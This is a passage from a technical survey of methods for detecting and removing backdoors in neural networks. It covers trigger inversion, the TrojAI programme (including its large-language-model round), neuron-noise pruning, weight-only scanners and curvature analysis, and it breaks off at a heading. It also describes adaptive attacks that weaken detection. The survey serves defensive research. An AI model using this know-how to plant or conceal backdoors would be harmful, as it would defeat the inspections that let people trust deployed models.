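The planted trigger does not have to be small for the search to work. In one test, the chessboard had an ℓ2 norm of 1.2, about the same as the average perturbation for pairs without a backdoor. The search found a fainter chessboard with a norm of about 0.10 that still worked, and it detected all 25 models. Evidently, a network can learn to respond to much weaker versions of the trigger than the one in its training data.

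A clean model can still cause a false alarm when two classes look alike, because a small change may be enough to make it misclassify one as the other. Xiang and colleagues can correct for pairs that the model already confuses, but not for similar classes that it usually tells apart. They also exclude backdoors triggered by visible objects, such as a pair of glasses, which may require larger changes than ordinary misclassification does.

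### Varying the region and the budget

A search designed for patches can miss faint triggers, and the reverse is also true. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, vary the area and strength of the perturbation to cover both. Their probe computes a separate untargeted perturbation for each image, so the images have only a wrong answer in common, not a pattern. This makes it a refinement of counting errors by class:

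1. Run PGD on the whole image with a budget of 4/255 and record the share of wrong answers.
2. Use the median-based outlier test to check whether the perturbed images favour one class, and flag the model if they do.
3. Otherwise, keep the half of the region where the loss is most sensitive, and raise the budget until the share of wrong answers is close to the original share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the region covers less than 3% of the image.

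The early stages resemble a faint trigger blended into the whole image, and the later ones resemble a bright patch. The probe keeps the share of wrong answers steady because an attack that is too strong hides the effect. With a budget of 32/255 on the whole image, almost every answer was wrong in both clean and backdoored models.

The table gives the reported detection accuracy as a percentage, with 60 clean and 60 backdoored models for each attack and dataset.

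| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 96.7 | 98.3 | 73.3 |
| Large patch | 93.3 | 93.3 | 48.3 |
| Blend, two strengths | 98.3 | 100 | 98.3–100 |
| WaNet | 90.0 | 88.3 | 78.3 |
| Input-Aware | 36.7 | 74.0 | 13.3 |

The average accuracies were 85.6%, 92.3% and 68.6%, compared with 70.8%, 80.6% and 56.1% for Neural Cleanse. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct on half of these models, so an accuracy of 13.3% makes sense only if the figures cover just the backdoored models, in which case the false positive rates are missing. The cutoffs were 3.5, 6.5 and 10.0 for the three datasets instead of the usual 2, and an inspector would need similar clean models to choose them.

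The poor results for Input-Aware fit Abad and colleagues' finding that small perturbations often fail to reach the target class of such backdoors. Varying the perturbation budget does not help when the errors are not concentrated in the target class.

### From pixels to internal features

WaNet's warping changes the pixels differently in each image, so no single pixel pattern can reproduce it. The warping may still change the network's activations in a similar way across images. Xiang and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea by adding the shared perturbation to the output of the first convolutional layer. They detected 88% to 100% of the backdoored models in each group, with no false alarms among the 25 clean models. This version also detected a pasted patch that their pixel search had missed.

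Because a change in activations may not correspond to any image an attacker could produce, FeatureRE searches for an image transformation and an activation pattern together (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*). A small network alters clean images, and a mask selects some of the activations in the last convolutional layer. FeatureRE averages the selected activations over the altered images, substitutes these averages into the activations of clean images and checks whether the remaining layers return the target class.

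Three limits keep the search from succeeding too easily. The transformation may change each image only slightly, the selected activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, and the mask may cover at most about 5% of the layer. FeatureRE flags the model if the pasted values send more than 80% of images to the target class. It uses this fixed cutoff instead of comparing classes.

Four CIFAR-10 tests, each with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models, compared FeatureRE with K-Arm, a pixel search that concentrates its effort on the most promising classes. On BadNets, FeatureRE correctly classified 98% of the models and K-Arm 100%. FeatureRE did better on the other three, with 93% against 73% on WaNet, 93% against 50% when the trigger was an image filter, and 95% against 55% on Input-Aware. It wrongly flagged one clean model in each test. Its average over these four tests and two other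 WaNet tests was 93%.

Allowing larger changes to the image raised the number of clean models wrongly flagged from one in 20 to three in 20. An attacker who knows the method can also train a network in which triggered images do not share such a clear internal pattern. When Wang and colleagues tested this, detection accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

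CEPA, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, lets the pixel changes vary freely between images but requires them to cause the same internal shift. If f(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer and δₓ is the perturbation for image x, it minimises the average of

−log p(t | x + δₓ) + λ · ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

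where μ is the average internal shift. The first term moves each image towards class t, and the second penalises shifts that differ from the average. The main score is σ/‖μ‖, where σ measures the spread of the shifts around μ. A low score means that the images moved together.

Suppose two images shift by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average shift is (3, 0), the spread is 1 and the score is 0.33. If they instead shift by (3, 1) and (−1, 3), each moves as far as before, but the score is 1. Li and colleagues expect ordinary adversarial perturbations to shift images in different directions, like the second pair, because nothing makes them use a common route.

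The results depend heavily on the choice of layer. Close to the output, the signal for the target class dominates whatever caused it, a problem that also affects comparisons of activations in late layers. In the fifth layer of a ResNet-18, CEPA identified the target class for all four types of trigger tested. In the thirteenth layer, it missed the chessboard trigger, and the clean model had an anomaly index of 2.02. Li and colleagues suggest testing several layers and flagging a model if any index reaches 2, but that rule would have flagged their clean model.

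The experiments included only one model for each trigger and one clean model on CIFAR-10, so the results show that the method can work but not how often. Detection took about 2 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 20 minutes to train the model, and 40 hours for CIFAR-100.

### Restricting the search with a diffusion model

An optimiser that can change every pixel freely may return an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a trigger. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DISTIL* that if the attacker used adversarial training, the recovered pattern may fool a clean model more than the backdoored one. *DISTIL* therefore guides the search with a diffusion model, which generates a realistic image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

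For each pair of classes, DISTIL steers an existing diffusion model with the gradient of

log( f(target | x) / f(source | x) )

where f is the suspect model's score for a class. At each of 50 steps, the program shifts the image towards a higher value and adds a little random noise, which tends to spoil fragile adversarial patterns. If the suspect model gives the finished image a probability of at least 0.95 for the target class, the image becomes a candidate trigger. Otherwise the program starts again, up to five times.

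The program checks whether a candidate works on many images only at the next stage, when it adds the candidate to other images from the source class. The score is the average probability of the target class minus that of the source class. A candidate that gives the target 0.90 and the source 0.05 scores 0.85, while one that gives the target 0.30 and the source 0.60 scores −0.30. The model's score is the highest score over all pairs of source and target classes. The search needs no data but this test does, although Mirzaei and colleagues describe DISTIL as needing none.

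The researchers tested DISTIL on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, using eleven attacks and three image datasets. DISTIL classified 88.5% of models correctly on average, about 7 percentage points more than the next best method. The collection had only one clean model per network design, so they added 100 more clean models. Any differences in how the clean and backdoored models were trained could have affected the scores. On traffic signs, DISTIL identified the correct target class for 65% to 85% of models, depending on the attack, compared with 20% to 65% for Neural Cleanse.

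An experiment without the diffusion model gives the best evidence that restricting the search helps. On six sets of image classifiers from TrojAI, searching pixels directly gave 57.4% to 74.5% accuracy, and searching with the diffusion model gave 81.8% to 86.0%. Both versions used clean images. The random noise contributed less, 1 to 4 points.

Repairing models by fine-tuning them with the recovered patterns shows that at least some of the patterns were related to the planted triggers. BPP, the trigger that reduces the number of colours, still worked on 97.6% of images after fine-tuning with Neural Cleanse's pattern, but on only 9.0% after fine-tuning with DISTIL's. For BadNets, the two patterns did almost equally well, with the trigger still working on 9.5% and 8.6% of images. Mirzaei and colleagues did not report fine-tuning on clean images alone, so it is unclear how much the patterns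 contributed in the BadNets case.

Searching every pair of source and target classes is slow when there are many classes. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one whose average activations differ most from the target's. Mirzaei and colleagues say this keeps the same detection power, but in their tests it lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.6 points.

### The TrojAI programme

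The largest shared test of these methods has been TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and work on removing backdoors. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the main research teams came from the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. NIST, Sandia National Laboratories, the Software Engineering Institute and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory handled testing.

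For each round of the programme, the testers built a new collection of clean and backdoored models, and the research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. Teams outside the programme could also submit detectors to a public leaderboard. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

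In the final report, Reese and colleagues divide the successful detectors into two families, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for reference, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too weak to detect. Trigger inversion needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

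Published trigger-inversion methods have had mixed results on the programme's image models. The table shows the percentage of models the methods classified correctly in tests by Mirzaei and colleagues.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 84.6 |
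| 10 (object detection) | 51.1 | 46.3 | 63.7 |
| 11 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 80.4 |

K-Arm did best in three of the first four rounds, where most triggers were patches. Later rounds included adversarially trained models and triggers that work only on one source class, and both older methods fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. DISTIL did better on classifiers, but its 63.7% on object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them, is too low for an inspector to rely on. Reconstructing a trigger did not guarantee higher accuracy. TRODO, which only measures how easily a model's confidence rises, came within 4 points of DISTIL in each of the first five rounds and beat it in two, although it fell far behind in round 11.

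These weak results are consistent with the final report's favourable verdict. The programme's teams developed their detectors round by round and were allowed to learn from example models labelled as clean or backdoored. Xiang and colleagues object that an inspector in practice would not have such examples. A team's competition score may therefore be higher than its method would achieve on a model from an unknown supplier.

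Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often failed when moved from one kind of AI to another, and that adapting them took considerable work. Text is especially difficult because it consists of separate words or word fragments, so a program cannot adjust a candidate trigger by small amounts as it can with pixels. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible. A trigger in these models can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which no fixed string of words would reproduce.

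## Locating suspicious neurons and weights with sensitivity maps

Trigger inversion produces an input pattern, but an inspector with full access can also search the network for the neurons and weights that turn a trigger into the target class. A sensitivity map helps by recording how strongly the output responds to a change in each input feature, neuron or weight. These maps have two main weaknesses. Neurons that respond to a trigger are often inactive on clean images, so ordinary gradients miss them, and many neurons that the network needs for its normal work are also sensitive.

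### Maps over inputs, neurons and weights

| Map | One value for each | What it can locate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel value | The part of an image that determines the answer | Cannot reveal a trigger that is absent from the image |
| Neuron | Neuron or channel | Units that respond to the trigger | One unit may serve both the backdoor and normal work |
| Weight | Connection | The connections through which the trigger acts | Millions of values to estimate, often from few images |

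A channel is the grid of activations that a convolutional layer produces by applying the same weights at every position in an image. Researchers usually treat a whole channel as one neuron.

Input maps mark the pixels that contribute most to a classifier's answer, and are most useful to someone who already has a suspicious image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides two tools for making them. On a triggered image, these maps can show whether the answer depends on the trigger. An inspector who has only clean images needs a map of neurons or weights.

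Sensitivity can mean the slope at a neuron's current setting or the effect of a larger change. The slope takes less computation, but the two measures can give opposite results for a backdoor neuron.

### A neuron that is silent on clean images

Suppose one neuron computes

max(0, 10t + 2u − 3)

where t measures the presence of the trigger and u measures some ordinary feature. The next layer adds 6 times the neuron's value to the target class's score. On a clean image with t = 0 and u = 1, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0, and the correct class leads the target class by 2 points. With the trigger, t = 1, the neuron outputs 9 and adds 54 points to the target class.

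On the clean image, a tiny change to u, either weight, or the bias leaves the sum below zero, so the output stays at 0. The gradients are therefore all zero, and a gradient map ranks this neuron among the least important in the network.

A larger change, multiplying both weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6, turns the sum into 14t + 2.8u − 1.8, which is 1 on the same clean image. The neuron now adds 6 points to the target class, which wins by 4 even without the trigger. Changes like these are called neuron noise, which means small relative changes to neurons' weights and biases, chosen to raise the model's error.

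A gradient search for neuron noise can still get stuck. If the program multiplies the weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, the sum on this image is −1 + 2δ − 3ξ. The neuron becomes active only when 2δ − 3ξ exceeds 1, so the gradient is zero if the search starts with no noise. A random start with both values between −0.4 and 0.4 activates the neuron about 13% of the time. Images with u above 1.5 also activate it slightly, and noise in earlier layers can raise u. A search over many images can therefore find the neuron in several ways, but it isn't guaranteed to.

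### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used neuron noise to decide which neurons to remove. Their method, ANP, first looks for the noise that does the most damage on clean images:

maximise over δ and ξ: the average of L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)

Here L is the loss, w the weights and b the biases. Each neuron has one δ, which applies to all its incoming weights, and one ξ. Every δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε. PGD can solve this problem the same way it finds adversarial perturbations of an image.

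Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one at every perturbation budget. When they misclassified an image, they usually predicted the target class, while the clean network's errors were mostly predictions of other classes.

Poisoning had also given the target class more training images (7,250, compared with 4,750 for each other class), which might have explained the result. To check, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on correctly labelled images with the same imbalance. It was about as resistant to noise as the first clean network. A network with a SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, was more sensitive and again favoured the target class. These controls make imbalance an unlikely cause, although the target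 was class 0 in every case and the comparison covers only a few networks.

The second stage learns a value m between 0 and 1 for each neuron, which multiplies its incoming weights:

minimise over m: α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · [the maximum over δ and ξ of L((m + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b)]

The first term keeps the network accurate without noise, and the second makes it resistant to the worst noise. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, the same budget as in the toy example. After 2,000 updates, the program removes every neuron with m below 0.2 by setting its incoming weights to zero. The toy neuron would then compute max(0, −3), which is 0 with or without the trigger.

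ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has relatively few values to learn. With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang obtained the following percentages before and after pruning.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97 → 0.45 | 93.73 → 90.20 |
| Blend | 100 → 0.46 | 94.82 → 93.44 |
| Input-Aware, one target | 98.49 → 0.88 | 93.89 → 92.62 |
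| Input-Aware, all-to-all | 92.88 → 0.86 | 94.10 → 92.79 |
| Label-consistent | 99.94 → 3.98 | 93.78 → 92.67 |
| SIG | 94.26 → 0.28 | 93.64 → 93.40 |

Fine-tuning on the same images with a high learning rate removed the backdoors almost as well, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 for ANP.

To test whether the noise was necessary, Wu and Wang learned the values of m without it. No value came close to zero, and the trigger kept working throughout. When they removed the lowest-ranked neurons anyway, the trigger stopped working after about 5% of them were gone, but accuracy on clean images soon fell sharply. Both rankings put backdoor neurons near the bottom, but only the one learned with noise separated them well from neurons the network needed.

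In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, ANP reduced the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0.43% by removing two neurons from the second layer, and accuracy on clean images was 99.04%. In the fully connected layer, ANP had to remove 150 of 512 neurons to reduce the attack success rate to 4.42%, and clean accuracy fell to 92.48%. Wu and Wang suspect that neurons associated with a simple trigger tend to be in early layers.

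Tests of ANP's reliability have given conflicting results. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ANP with its default settings on a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor, and the trigger still worked on 97.24% of images. Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% for the same dataset, network design and type of trigger. They describe ANP as insensitive to its settings, but Wu and colleagues found in BackdoorBench that the pruning settings strongly affect both trigger success and clean accuracy. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't tune these settings by measuring how often it works.

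### Sensitive neurons that do normal work

A neuron can be sensitive because the network depends on it. Suppose a second neuron in the toy network computes max(0, 5u − 1) and adds its value to the correct class's score. On the clean image, it contributes 4 points. Multiplying its weight by 0.6 and its bias by 1.4 reduces the contribution to 1.6. This turns the correct class's lead of 2 into a deficit of 0.4, so noise in this useful neuron also flips the answer.

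Removing the backdoor neuron does not change the scores on the clean image, but removing the useful one puts the correct class 2 points behind. The first term of ANP's second objective penalises this error, so ANP searches for neurons that are both sensitive to noise and unnecessary on the available clean images.

A legitimate neuron can meet both conditions. For example, a neuron that recognises snow-covered signs would stay inactive if none of the inspector's images showed snow. Noise could activate it and cause errors, and removing it would not reduce accuracy on those images. The fewer images an inspector has, the more neurons will seem unnecessary. When Wu and Wang reduced the clean set from 500 images to 50, accuracy loss rose to between 4 and 8 points, depending on the attack.

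A sensitive neuron is not necessarily part of a backdoor, and the best evidence for this comes from networks that have none. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, applied ANP to clean networks trained on four datasets. Accuracy fell from 95.21% to 92.28% on CIFAR-10, from 97.87% to 93.08% on GTSRB, from 62.56% to 58.20% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 77.06% to 73.52% on ImageNet, because ANP removed neurons that the networks used to classify ordinary inputs.

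Searching harder for noise doesn't always help. With a budget of 0.4 and one search step per update, ANP removed 233 neurons from a network with a Blend backdoor, and the trigger then worked on 0.46% of images. With ten steps, it removed 296 neurons, but the trigger still worked on 31.34%. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes too many neurons sensitive for ANP to pick out the right ones. With a budget of 0.1, more steps helped, and ten steps reduced the trigger's success rate from 65.19% to 0.90%.

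A sensitivity map gives an inspector a list of candidate neurons. Researchers who know the trigger can remove these neurons and test whether the trigger still works, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test. Even if the removal disables the trigger, other inputs may still be misclassified as the target class. A neuron may also matter only in combination with neurons in other layers.

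### Batch normalisation and Adversarial Weight Masking

Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images and then applies a learned scale and shift. The rescaling can cancel neuron noise. For example, if a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 before normalisation, multiplying its weights by 1.4 gives 2.8, 5.6 and 8.4. Both sets normalise to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so later layers receive the same numbers. Wu and Wang avoid this by perturbing the learned scale and shift instead.

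Chai and Chen (2022) point out in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* that pruning at the normalisation layer removes a whole channel, including anything it contributes to normal classification. A large network may have other channels that carry the same information, but a small one may not. In a simplified VGG network with six convolutional layers, Chai and Chen had difficulty finding a pruning threshold that both stopped the trigger and kept clean accuracy high. They also found that ANP needs enough clean images. With only 10, the errors caused by neuron noise were no longer concentrated in the target class.

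Their alternative, Adversarial Weight Masking, learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every weight. It can weaken one connection and leave the rest of the channel intact. Since neuron noise was uninformative with so few images, they replaced it with a universal perturbation Δ of the input:

minimise over m: α · L(x; m·θ) + β · [the maximum over Δ of L(x + Δ; m·θ)] + γ · (the sum of m)

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights, and the absolute changes in Δ sum to at most a fixed limit. The last term pushes the multipliers towards zero, so a weight keeps its strength only if it helps with clean images. In the toy neuron, the method could shrink the weight of 10 on the trigger and leave the weight of 2 on the ordinary feature.

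The search for Δ counts any misclassification as a success, because the target class is unknown. It may therefore find an ordinary universal perturbation instead of a substitute for the trigger. Masking would then remove a natural weakness, which could still make the network more robust, but the masked weights would not be evidence of a backdoor.

Karim and colleagues compared the two methods on 14 attacks against CIFAR-10 networks. Both reduced the attack success rate by about 90 points on average. Clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points with weight masking and 4.6 with ANP, so the finer control brought little benefit in these tests. However, the tests used full-sized networks and about 500 clean images, while Chai and Chen designed their method for smaller networks and fewer images.

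### From neuron noise to a detector

ANP repairs a network without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. BAN, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses neuron noise to make that decision. In their tests, the effect of the noise varied considerably from one random start to another, so they combined it with a mask over the last activations before the class scores. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use PGD to find neuron noise that raises the loss on clean images.
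2. Learn a mask that selects the activations needed for correct answers in the network without noise.
3. Run clean images through the noisy network, keep only the activations outside the mask, and flag the model if the answers concentrate in one class.

If h is the list of last activations and y is the correct label, the second step solves

minimise over m: L(h·m, y) − L(h·(1 − m), y) + λ · (the sum of m)

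The first two terms favour a mask m whose selected activations give correct answers while the rest give wrong ones. Without the third term, the mask could select almost every activation. The remaining activations would then be close to zero and could not support correct answers, whether or not the network had a backdoor.

In BAN's test, a small fully connected network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class when it had a BadNets backdoor and 419 when it was clean. The larger experiment used CIFAR-10 and three network designs, with 20 models of each type per design. The table shows how many of the 60 models of each type the detectors flagged.

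| Models | BAN | FeatureRE | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| BadNets | 59 | 46 | 56 |
| Blend | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| WaNet | 59 | 47 | 34 |
| Input-Aware | 59 | 37 | 0 |
| BPP | 58 | 33 | 9 |

BAN classified 97.2% of the models correctly, compared with 72.5% for FeatureRE and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. BAN raised no false alarms on the 60 clean models, but with a sample that small, its long-run false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. These results may understate FeatureRE's accuracy, because Xu and colleagues loosened its limits after the default settings failed even on BadNets, and looser limits can cause more false alarms.

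BAN is fairly fast because it does not search each class separately. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and about 19 minutes on a network for 200 ImageNet classes.

The mask is the less convincing part of the method. For one BadNets model, the loss was 0.21 with the selected activations and 0.26 with the rest, so both sets supported correct answers and the mask barely distinguished them. BAN still flagged 59 of the 60 BadNets models, probably because of the neuron noise. The mask also depends heavily on λ. In one CIFAR-10 example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced the sum of the mask, which can be at most 8,192, from 7,898 to 597.

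After flagging a model, BAN can repair it by fine-tuning with neuron noise. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the BadNets trigger working on 87.8% of images and the Blend trigger on almost all of them.

Clean accuracy fell further on larger datasets, by 3.0 to 8.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet and by 4.5 to 7.1 points on the 200 ImageNet classes. Most of this loss is probably due to fine-tuning on few images, since ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about as much or more in five of the six cases.

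### Inspecting weights without images

Some methods, such as channel Lipschitz pruning (Zheng et al., 2022), need no clean images. This method removes channels that could greatly magnify a change in their input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that causes it. For a single neuron of the toy type, with changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, the constant is the length of the weight vector. It is √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, for the backdoor neuron and 5 for the useful neuron. The calculation uses only the weights, so it works even though the backdoor neuron is inactive on clean images.

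A high Lipschitz constant in one channel doesn't necessarily make the whole network sensitive, because later layers may ignore that channel. Xu and colleagues criticise channel Lipschitz pruning for not examining this relationship thoroughly. The method also calculates an upper bound on each channel's constant instead of the exact value. In BackdoorBench, the trigger usually survived this pruning more often when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to remove them all without losing clean accuracy.

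The constant also depends on how the network distributes its weights between layers. Dividing the toy neuron's weights and bias by 10 gives max(0, t + 0.2u − 0.3), and multiplying the next layer's weight by 10 raises it from 6 to 60. The network's outputs stay the same, but the neuron's constant falls from 10.2 to 1.02. A comparison within its layer might then miss the neuron, although the weight of 60 could stand out in the next layer. Neuron noise does not have this problem because it is relative. Multiplying the new weights by 1.4 and the new bias by 0.6 still adds 6 points to the target class.

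Two detectors published in 2026 examine only the end of the network, where every trigger must eventually raise the target class's score. DFBScanner, presented by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, reads the weights and biases of the final layer. If a trigger shifts the last activations from f to f + d, the target class t beats another class j when

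(w_t − w_j)·f + (w_t − w_j)·d + (b_t − b_j) > 0

where w and b are each class's final weights and bias. The first term is the ordinary difference between the classes, and the other two have to overcome it.

Different combinations of weights and biases can let a trigger switch the prediction to the target class. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points, not counting the biases, and the trigger raises one activation by 2. If the target class's weight on that activation is 4 higher than the correct class's, the target class gains 8 points on the correct class and overtakes it. If the weight is only 2 higher, the target class gains 4 points and also needs a bias more than 1 point higher. In the models Yu and colleagues examined, some backdoors clearly raised the target class's weights, while a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor had an unusually high bias instead. A detector that checks only the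 average weight can therefore miss backdoors.

DFBScanner combines several measures of the weights and biases and compares the result with a reference pattern for clean models. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, 12 network designs and 20 trigger types, it detected 97.17% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. It took about one millisecond per model.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which feeds random numbers directly into the network's head, the last block that produces the class scores. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 if the head normally receives non-negative activations, and are centred on zero if it receives both signs. If poisoning has enlarged the target class's region, the responses should concentrate in that class. The method resembles earlier tests with noisy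 images, but its noise skips the layers that process the image. HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

In a set of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, DFBScanner would wrongly flag about 9 clean models and HTell about 21. But both are fast enough that a repository could scan every upload and run slower tests only on the flagged models. Both detectors can identify a suspected target class, but not which earlier neurons detect the trigger.

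### The dispute over loss curvature

Researchers have also looked for signs of a backdoor in the curvature of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so the effect of a small change in the weights depends on the second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Moving the weights a distance d in that direction raises the loss by about λ_max·d²/2. For d = 0.05, the increase is about 0.63 if λ_max is 500 but only 0.006 if it is 5.

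Karim and colleagues conclude that backdoored models converge to sharper minima than clean ones. They measured λ_max between 514 and 718 for CIFAR-10 networks with eight kinds of backdoor. Wu and colleagues used the same dataset, network design and poisoning rate, but found that most backdoored models were fairly flat on clean images. WaNet was an exception, with a λ_max of 176.2.

The two groups measured the loss on different data. Wu and colleagues used 1,024 images and calculated the curvature separately for clean and triggered ones. Karim and colleagues used training data that included triggered images with their true labels. A network with a working backdoor gives those images the target label instead, so it is very far from a minimum of that loss.

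The choice of label affects the curvature directly. For the usual logarithmic loss, the Hessian for one image has two parts. The first depends on the network's class probabilities but not on the label. The second is

the sum over classes k of (p_k − y_k) · H_k

where p_k is the network's probability for class k, y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of that class's score before the conversion to probabilities. Suppose the network gives a triggered image a probability of 0.99 for the target class and 0.01 for the true class. With the target label, the factors p_k − y_k are −0.01 and 0.01, so the second part almost vanishes. With the true label, they are 0.99 and −0.99, or 99 times as large. The same network can therefore look flat or sharp depending on the label.

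Some backdoored models were also sharp when measured separately on triggered images, so labels do not explain every difference. Wu and colleagues found this sharpness for BadNets and for several triggers that vary between images, including Input-Aware and WaNet. For SIG and two other triggers, the loss was flatter on triggered images than on clean ones.

The groups also disagree about how repair affects sharpness. Karim and colleagues found that ANP reduced λ_max for a BadNets model from 573.8 to 8.4. Wu and colleagues found that after ANP, models were sharper on both clean and triggered images. The choice of data could again explain much of the disagreement. A repaired network that classifies triggered images correctly fits their true labels well and their target labels badly. Curvature on clean images could have risen in both studies if the rise was small compared with the drop Karim and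 colleagues measured on triggered images with true labels.

Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem that gives a larger upper bound on curvature for a backdoored model than for a clean one. However, a larger upper bound does not imply larger curvature. The proof also relies on an informal argument that the network is especially sensitive in the weights responsible for the backdoor.

The success of their repair method is also weak evidence for the theory. The method fine-tunes a network on clean images with a penalty related to curvature, and it reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 1.86%. Without the penalty, the rate still fell to 5.54%, so the rest of the procedure caused most of the reduction.

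Curvature also depends on how a network divides the same calculation between layers. In the toy network, suppose we divide the neuron's weights and bias by 10 and multiply the next layer's weight by 10. Every output stays the same, but the second derivative with respect to each of the neuron's own weights becomes 100 times as large, unless it is zero. Comparing curvature across network designs or training procedures is therefore unreliable without a correction for scale.

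An inspector without the trigger can measure curvature only on clean images, where most of the backdoored models in BackdoorBench were flat. A better test of the theory would compare the curvature of many clean and backdoored networks on the same clean images, then on triggered images with each of the two labels.

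## Tracing the paths a trigger takes through a network

A trigger changes the classifier's prediction through a chain of neurons that runs from the input to the target class's score. Pruning methods such as ANP rate neurons one at a time, so they do not show which neurons work together. Path methods try to recover the whole chain. They differ mainly in what the inspector must already have, from a few clean images to the trigger itself.

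### Active paths

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For any single input, each neuron is therefore either off or linear. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund et al., 2025) defines an active path as a series of connected weights that links an input feature to an output, directly or through hidden neurons. A neuron that is off breaks every path through it.

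With two hidden layers, the score of one class is

s(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where D₁ and D₂ are matrices that keep the neurons that are on and set the others to zero. Multiplying this out gives

s(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

where the list of coefficients β₁ to βₙ is W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, and β₀ collects all the terms with biases. Each βⱼ is the sum, over every active path from feature j, of the product of the weights along that path. It is also the slope of the score with respect to feature j, so a program can get all the coefficients from one gradient calculation without listing any paths. The formula is exact as long as the input changes too little to switch any neuron on or off.

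The toy backdoor neuron max(0, 10t + 2u − 3) adds 6 times its value to the target class's score. It has two possible paths, one from the trigger feature t and one from u. When t and u are both 1, the neuron is on and contributes 60t + 12u − 18 = 54 points. The path from t has a weight of 10 × 6 = 60. When t is 0 and u is 1, the neuron is off and neither path is active, so someone who examines only clean inputs would not see the trigger's path.

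### Tracing a backdoor in an intrusion detector

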